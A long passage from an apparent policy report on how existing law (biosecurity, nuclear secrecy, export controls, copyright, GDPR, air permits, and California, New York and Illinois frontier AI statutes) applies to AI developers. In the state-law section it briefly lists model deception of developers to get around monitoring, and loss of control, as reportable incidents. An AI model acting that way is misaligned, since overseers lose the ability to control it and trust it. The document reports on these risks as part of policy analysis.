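The July 2026 federal policy on dangerous pathogens makes the same distinction between computational and laboratory work. A scientist who seeks federal money to make or alter a dangerous organism faces the usual ban or review, even if a computer produced the design. But the US Government does not prohibit purely computational research, including building a model and using it to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the field. The policy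 places no requirements on a private company that trains such a model with its own money.

The select agent rules do not cover the model either, because a computer file is not an organism, a toxin or genetic material. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI in biology.

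The absence of such a law matters more now that scientists have used AI to design working viruses. A Stanford team described the work in a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that the viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known ones. The developers had also kept viruses that infect plants and animals out of the model's training data. These precautions were largely voluntary. Anyone can download the model, and other researchers have already adapted it to different tasks, so its developers cannot ensure that later users will be as careful.

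Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, told Pappas that scientists should not extend such work to viruses of more complex life without safeguards. Bloomfield and his colleagues propose limiting access to the most dangerous training data, much as laboratories limit access to the most dangerous pathogens. But nobody knows how much data a model needs. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND asks whether a model would need data on flu viruses to re-create the 1918 pandemic strain, or whether more general data would be enough. If general data is enough, restricting a few files will not help much.

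Laws that apply only above a threshold of training compute would probably not cover biological models like Evo 2. This large DNA model, released in 2025 by the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual formula, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the 10^26 threshold that lawmakers have used for frontier models. In testimony, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to instead let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, define the narrow group of biological models that could endanger society. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites researchers who say that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Many of these developers are universities and non-profits, so this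 criticism isn't only about AI companies.

The government has instead put binding conditions on turning designs into physical DNA. A policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, which check the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls on Congress to extend screening to other buyers. Screening can stop a dangerous design whichever model produced it, but in 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past suppliers' checks. Microsoft helped to fix the software.

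General-purpose chatbots raise a different problem, because a company may be the first to see what a scientist is planning. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that since the previous December it had disrupted five cases in which people might have used its models to help develop biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that two involved research to make dangerous viruses more harmful or transmissible. Anthropic said these people were working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. The duty to stop and report in the July 2026 policy applies to federally funded scientists and their institutions, but not to AI companies that notice such work.

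### Nuclear secrets

Besides licensing nuclear material, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy. The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The reference article *Restricted Data* notes that the definition covers "all data" on these subjects except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law treats it as classified from the start, no matter who works it out.

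An AI model could therefore produce classified information from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues that the act may well apply to AI and could override state laws on nuclear risks. But the courts have never settled how far the doctrine reaches. The *Progressive* case ended without a definitive ruling, according to the reference article *Born secret*. Prosecuting a company for an unexpected answer from its chatbot would also be hard, because the main offence of disclosing Restricted Data requires intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or reason to believe that the disclosure would do so.

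The law has a more immediate effect on testing. Testers can't tell whether a model gives away weapons secrets unless they know which answers are correct, and most AI company employees don't have the clearance to be told. In 2024 staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, according to *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (Werner, 2025). The work also helped the two organisations develop safeguards against nuclear misuse. Anthropic took part voluntarily. The Atomic Energy Act punishes certain disclosures but does not require developers to have their models tested before release.

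### Chemical weapons inspectors

No comparable secrecy law covers chemical weapons, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, sends inspectors to chemical plants. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW cannot make a private company hand over its model evaluations or the results of its attempts to break its own safeguards.

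The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, which declare certain chemicals and factories and pass laws to control their own citizens and companies. Routine inspections check those declarations, which don't cover AI models. A member state that suspects a violation can also demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years, and the inspectors would be looking for evidence that a country had broken the treaty. The US law that implements the treaty makes it a crime to knowingly help someone make a chemical weapon. A company that deliberately did so could be prosecuted, but the law does not require it to test its models or report the results.

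Companies have started to hire their own specialists. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and OpenAI reportedly sought a similar researcher. Sofi compares these employees to treaty inspectors who answer to a company's board. The comparison is too generous to the companies because these employees, unlike inspectors, test their own employer's product. Sofi mainly proposes requiring companies to submit such tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

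### Export controls on weights, chips and know-how

The United States briefly had a rule aimed directly at frontier models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes two large exemptions. Developers could still publish weights openly, and they would not have needed a licence for a closed model weaker than the best open one. Companies that stored the most advanced weights abroad would have had to meet strict security conditions.

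Even if fully enforced, the rule would not have restricted most of a developer's work. A company could have trained a model in the United States, used it internally and sold access through an app, because none of this sends the weights abroad. The rule was meant to keep powerful models away from rival countries, and it did not require developers to show that their models were safe.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce did not rescind it until 19 November 2026. For eighteen months, a company that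 exported covered weights without a licence would have broken a binding rule. Because the government had said it would not enforce that rule, the charge of ignoring the rules fits the regulator better than the companies in this case.

The rescission removed the special export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). General export law still applies, so a company may need a licence to send even ordinary software to a sanctioned country, a blacklisted organisation or a foreign weapons programme.

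Chips face much tighter controls. Companies need licences to send the most advanced ones, and related software and technology, to countries including China, Russia and several Gulf states. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass the chips on. American companies can still supply their own operations in those five countries if they file reports. An AI developer that wants to build a data centre in the Gulf may therefore need federal permission for its chips, although it needs none for the model it trains on them.

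The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides at least 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

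Export law can also apply inside a company's offices. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the government may treat this as an export to the employee's home country, even if it happens in the United States. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 left such disclosures out of their main new licence requirement, but older controls on semiconductor technology still cover some of them. A developer that designs its own chips may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer can join the project. Research on the models themselves is much less likely to need one, and export law generally does not cover technology that a company has already published.

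## Copyright, privacy and pollution law during training

Copyright, privacy and air pollution law apply to the ordinary work of training a model, which research rules and export controls mostly don't cover. Developers copy books, collect personal data and use huge amounts of electricity, some of which they generate themselves. Any of these activities can be illegal, whatever the finished model does. The most concrete accusations that AI companies have broken existing rules concern these activities, although courts have so far confirmed few of them.

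### Fair use

A developer has to copy a book before it can train a model on it. American copyright law forbids this without permission unless an exception applies, and AI companies mostly rely on the one for fair use. The company has to prove this defence, and judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of replacing the original
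- the nature of the work, since novels get stronger protection than factual writing
- the share of the work that the company copied
- the effect on the market for the work

Developers usually copy whole books for commercial purposes, which weakens a fair-use defence. They argue that training is transformative because it uses the text to adjust a model's parameters, not to give people something to read. Authors reply that they lose licence fees and that the models' output competes with their books. Most of the dispute is therefore about two of the fair-use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the books. A company that loses can owe between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if it infringed wilfully, so a claim covering many books can run to billions of dollars.

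### Anthropic's pirated books

In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites such as Library Genesis. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The public learned much of this only through the lawsuit, whereas European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

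In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use but keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He found the training highly transformative and compared the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan books, since it had paid for each copy and only changed its format. He ruled against the pirated library because Anthropic could have obtained the books lawfully, and he ordered a trial on that part of the case.

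The company agreed to settle in August 2025, before the trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works and a fund of $1.5 billion:

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,100 per work

This is about four times the statutory minimum of $750 per work, which would have totaled $362 million. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion. The agreement allows up to 25% of the fund to go to legal fees, which would leave about $2,300 per work before other costs. The settlement covers far fewer than seven million works because many of the downloads were duplicates and only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time are included. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works.

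Anthropic did not admit liability, and no jury considered the case, so the settlement does not prove a breach. It is still stronger evidence than an allegation alone, because a judge had already rejected the company's main defence for the pirated library. The authors gave up their claims over past copying but kept any claims about Claude's output and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Several people have appealed against the settlement, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

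JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) points out that Alsup's ruling still permits training on books that a company acquired lawfully. That is a victory for the industry, but a limited one, because other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling. The settlement sets no precedent either.

### Two rulings that complicate the industry's victory

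Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta won on the question of training, but Chhabria disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. The authors lost because they presented almost no evidence that this was happening to their own books. Meta had also tested whether Llama could be made to reproduce the books, and never got more than about 50 words from any of them.

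EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both judges ruled only on the evidence before them. Chhabria's decision prevents only those thirteen authors from suing Meta again over the same training, so other writers can still sue with better evidence. The decision also left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

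An AI developer did lose an important case in 2026. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross and took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for court decisions. On 29 September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a finding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the use was not fair because Ross wanted to compete directly and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

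This is a proven breach, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Ross's software only found passages in existing court decisions and did not write anything. Ross was also a small company and no longer operates. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, although copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in such cases soon. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania but not in California, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta.

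Commentators disagree about how widely the ruling will apply. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the principle that nobody can own the wording of an idea if there are only a few ways to express it. The first judge in the case also found the fair use question difficult. He declined to settle it in 2023, then changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025).

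In April 2026, by contrast, the Third Circuit had found that an online database called UpCodes was probably making fair use of building standards when it republished them word for word, because lawmakers had made those standards part of the law. The case did not involve AI training. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the owner of the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. Like *Kadrey*, the ruling suggests that evidence of lost sales could decide many of the remaining cases. Until higher courts rule on generative models, the claim that training on copyrighted books is itself illegal remains unsettled.

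### Personal data and the Italian fine

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, even if they have posted it on a public website. A company that uses such information needs one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task or legitimate interests.

Developers can hardly ask everyone whose name appears on the web for consent, and they have no contract with most of them, so they tend to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. The developer has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. In December 2024 Europe's privacy regulators said that training could meet this test, depending on the facts of each case. People can object to the use of their data,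 and sensitive information, such as health records, needs a further justification. In May 2025 a court in Cologne, Germany, refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the best-known action against a leading developer. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Within days the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took the service offline in Italy for about a month. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported its conclusion that OpenAI had used personal data for training "without having an adequate legal basis". The authority also objected to OpenAI's privacy notices, lack of age checks and failure to notify it of the March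 fault. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court.

The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. This ground concerned the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, under which a company with its main European base in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator. OpenAI had no European base when the Italian investigation began, but it set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the authority decided on the fine. The court held that the authority had lost jurisdiction by then, as Rijo explains in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*.

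After the annulment, the Italian decision can't count as a proven breach, but the court did not find that OpenAI had complied with the law either. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the outcome as evidence of a structural weakness in enforcement. The rule has a reasonable purpose, to spare companies dozens of parallel investigations, but in this case three years of proceedings ended without a court deciding whether the training was lawful.

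The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the wider record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count omits the €5 million fine that the same Italian authority imposed in 2025 on the maker of the Replika companion chatbot. But Replika's maker is not a frontier developer, and no comparable penalty over training stands against OpenAI.

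### xAI's gas turbines

Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX now owns, trains its Grok models in two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It did not want to wait for enough power from the grid, so it installed generators driven by gas turbines, which resemble jet engines. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde.

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution. The threshold for most new plants is 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. The permit requires the best available pollution controls. A major source also needs a separate permit to operate. States issue most of these permits under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. Other rules cover vehicles and some portable engines.

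At its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, xAI ran turbines for about a year without an air permit. It classed them as "non-road engines", a category for temporary or movable machines, according to TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*. County officials accepted that these turbines needed no permit if they stayed less than a year. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines from the air in early 2025, and in July the county issued a permit for 15. In January 2026 the EPA clarified that such turbines had to meet the same federal requirements as stationary power plants.

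By then xAI had also installed 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* that Mississippi officials had told the company in a letter that it could run them without an air permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile". The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under a provision that lets private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act. Its lawyers estimate that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and write in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the nearest homes are half a mile away.

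The company kept expanding while it argued that it was exempt. It had 57 turbines in Southaven by June 2026, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The NAACP asked the court to shut them down until xAI had permits. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports that the NAACP disputed the "mobile" label by noting that each turbine was over 100 feet long and weighed 200,000 pounds.

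Some lawyers expected xAI to win. Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) argued in April that citizens could sue only to enforce existing requirements, and that no permit rule clearly covered temporary turbines. Mississippi had also approved a permit in March for 41 permanent turbines at the site, and the NAACP and other groups appealed the permit. But the permitted plant was still under construction, and xAI planned to use the temporary turbines until early 2027.

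In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, and the head of the EPA supported the request, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). The government cited national security, and xAI told an appeals court that the military was using Grok to select targets. *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that in October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the suit. The Justice Department filed a new complaint on 23 October, again arguing that the suit could not continue over its objection.

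A week later Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP could sue, that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional. She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), and that question was still open in late 2026.

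The state had told xAI that it needed no permit, so the company was not simply ignoring its regulator. But a state official's letter does not settle what federal law requires, and xAI kept adding turbines after the lawsuit had put that letter in doubt. If xAI loses, the penalty may not be much of a deterrent. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026) gives the maximum as $124,400 per day of violation, or about $45 million a year, while Mississippi's governor puts xAI's investment in the state at $20 billion. An order to shut down the turbines would probably hurt the company more.

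### Why a dangerous model can comply

Copyright protects authors' control over their work and their income from it, the GDPR protects people whose data a company uses, and the Clean Air Act protects people who breathe the air around a plant. In general, only those people, or officials and groups acting for them, can bring a case. A virologist who fears that a model will help someone make a pathogen cannot bring a case over that risk under any of these laws.

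A developer could therefore comply with all three laws while training a model that helps people build weapons, as long as it licensed the books, handled personal data properly and bought power from the grid. Training a model that only recommends films could still break all three. A more capable model may even have a better fair use defence, because a tool with many new uses is easier to call transformative, but on Chhabria's reasoning its ability to produce competing books would weaken that defence.

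The remedies follow the same pattern. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but kept the models it had trained. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy after improving its privacy notices and giving people a way to object to training, but nobody had to test what the model could do. If a court shut down xAI's turbines, training might slow, but the company could return to full speed once it had permits or another source of power.

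The Clean Air Act requires a form of the prior approval that critics want for AI. In Mississippi, xAI needed permission to build its permanent power plant, but not to train the model that the plant would serve. The GDPR comes a little closer to a safety review. Before a company uses personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, it must assess that risk in writing and, if it cannot reduce the risk enough, consult the regulator. But the assessment covers the company's own use of the data, so it need not consider what others could do with the finished model.

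## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike copyright, privacy and air pollution rules, the laws passed by California, New York and Illinois address the harm a finished model could do, or help someone do. All three rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and follow it.

California's governor signed the first of these laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began as a stricter bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York's governor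 signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the amendment containing them became law on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the whole text with one that closely follows California's law and does not ban dangerous releases. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

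Illinois followed with little opposition. Its SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. That consensus formed around the milder option, as California and New York each considered a bill that could have stopped a release but then enacted a law that requires the company to describe the release.

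### Which companies and models the laws cover

The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other substantial training. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

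Most of the duties fall on large developers. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and still count as small, because investment does not count as revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that broke these rules would face no fine under the laws themselves.

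Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI legislation, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

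- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. Under the single-incident test, a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, committed using a model, would not count even though the victims would lose $2 billion in total, because each fraud is far below the threshold. A chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide would not meet the test either. Other laws may cover such harms, but a safety framework under SB 53 doesn't have to.

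### Rules that a company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it addresses that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from its internal use of a model.

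Under the act, each company decides which capabilities are too dangerous, which tests to run and what result should stop a release. However, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that the commitments a company makes in its framework are legally binding. A company that departs from its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

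Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside evaluator will test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release. SB 53 does not require such a test, but it makes the promise binding, so California's attorney general can sue the company if it releases a model without the test. Before 2026, breaking the promise would at most have been grounds for a claim that the company had misled consumers.

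The drawback is that a company is easier to punish for breaking a precise promise than a vague one. If the company had written that it "may use outside evaluators where appropriate", the attorney general would have very little to enforce. A company can also rewrite its framework. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the act doesn't explicitly require it to do so before the change takes effect. On a literal reading, a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the new text several weeks later.

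Supporters think this flexibility is worth its drawbacks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. They propose a "trust but verify" approach. Companies, which have most of the expertise, would choose their own methods and disclose their evidence, and public bodies would check it.

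This is a good argument for letting companies choose their tests, but a weaker one for having no minimum standard. The FDA does not dictate every animal study before a drug trial, but it can halt the trial if it decides the results do not show that the risk is reasonable. SB 53 does not require a company to convince anyone outside it that the risk is reasonable.

Verification is also weak in California. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports from developers and must review those about critical safety incidents, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company, order a test or stop a release. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California will have to improve its ability to carry out evaluations and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one author has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another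 has joined Anthropic.

### What developers must disclose

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the type of removal and keep the full version for five years.

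A company can publish the report on the day it releases the model, so officials and outside scientists may have no time to study the report before millions of people have the model. The rule helps officials and scientists judge the company afterwards.

SB 53 also covers some of what happens before a model is released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Few other rules in the United States apply to a model that only its developer's staff can use. But developers only have to summarise assessments they have made, and the public can't see the summaries because the act exempts them from the state's public records law.

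The same exemption covers incident reports. A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
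- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A foreign government could therefore steal the weights of the world's most powerful model, and the developer would not have to tell California under this rule unless somebody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody, also fits these categories poorly. Other dangerous fields require reports much earlier. For example, a laboratory must report the release of a select agent even if nobody falls ill. Such reports let regulators learn from near misses, whereas three of California's four categories require actual harm.

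From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that anonymises and combines details of the incidents it has reviewed. Outsiders will probably be able to count incidents but may not be able to tell which company had them or whether it reported them on time.

Employees may be a better source of evidence. A developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

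Other staff have less protection. Kodama and Chen point out that California's general labour law covers any employee in the state who reasonably believes that the employer has broken a law. An ordinary engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law is in a weaker position, which matters because much dangerous conduct may be lawful.

### How New York and Illinois differ

The table sets out the main differences for large developers.

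| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief or determination | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
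| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Prior approval | None | None | None |

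New York's shorter deadline also has a clearer starting point. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened, so a company cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so the deadline doesn't apply to events outside that definition. New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while California requires them to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. The new office can consider further reporting requirements, which gives New York some room to tighten the system without a new statute.

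The most important addition is Illinois's audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit. California's SB 53 already contains nearly the same requirement for anonymous internal reporting as the Illinois law, although the law firm presents it as an Illinois improvement on California's whistleblower rules.

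Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may limit viewing to its own premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on the company's internal controls, any material departures from the rules and whether the company has substantially complied. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

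These audits will address a weakness in the other two laws by having an outsider check whether a company followed its framework. Passing an audit will not show that a model is safe, because a company could pass by following a lax framework. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

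In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the fines in the table. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets protected employees sue over retaliation. The fines are small for the companies involved. Even for a developer that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Several violations could cost more, but none of the acts explains how to count them. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard, for example, might count as one violation or as one for every day the model stays available.

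None of the three laws requires prior approval. The closest equivalent in California's is the transparency report, which a company publishes without needing anyone's permission. In New York and Illinois, one provision is worded more like a licence. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and neither act gives officials grounds to refuse it because a model is dangerous. The state office or agency that receives the statements can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. The filing requirement is a much weaker control than select agent registration.

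California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois bars local governments from regulating frontier models. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot regulate these risks as Cambridge regulated genetic engineering. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and Congress could override all three state laws.

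### Powerful models below the threshold

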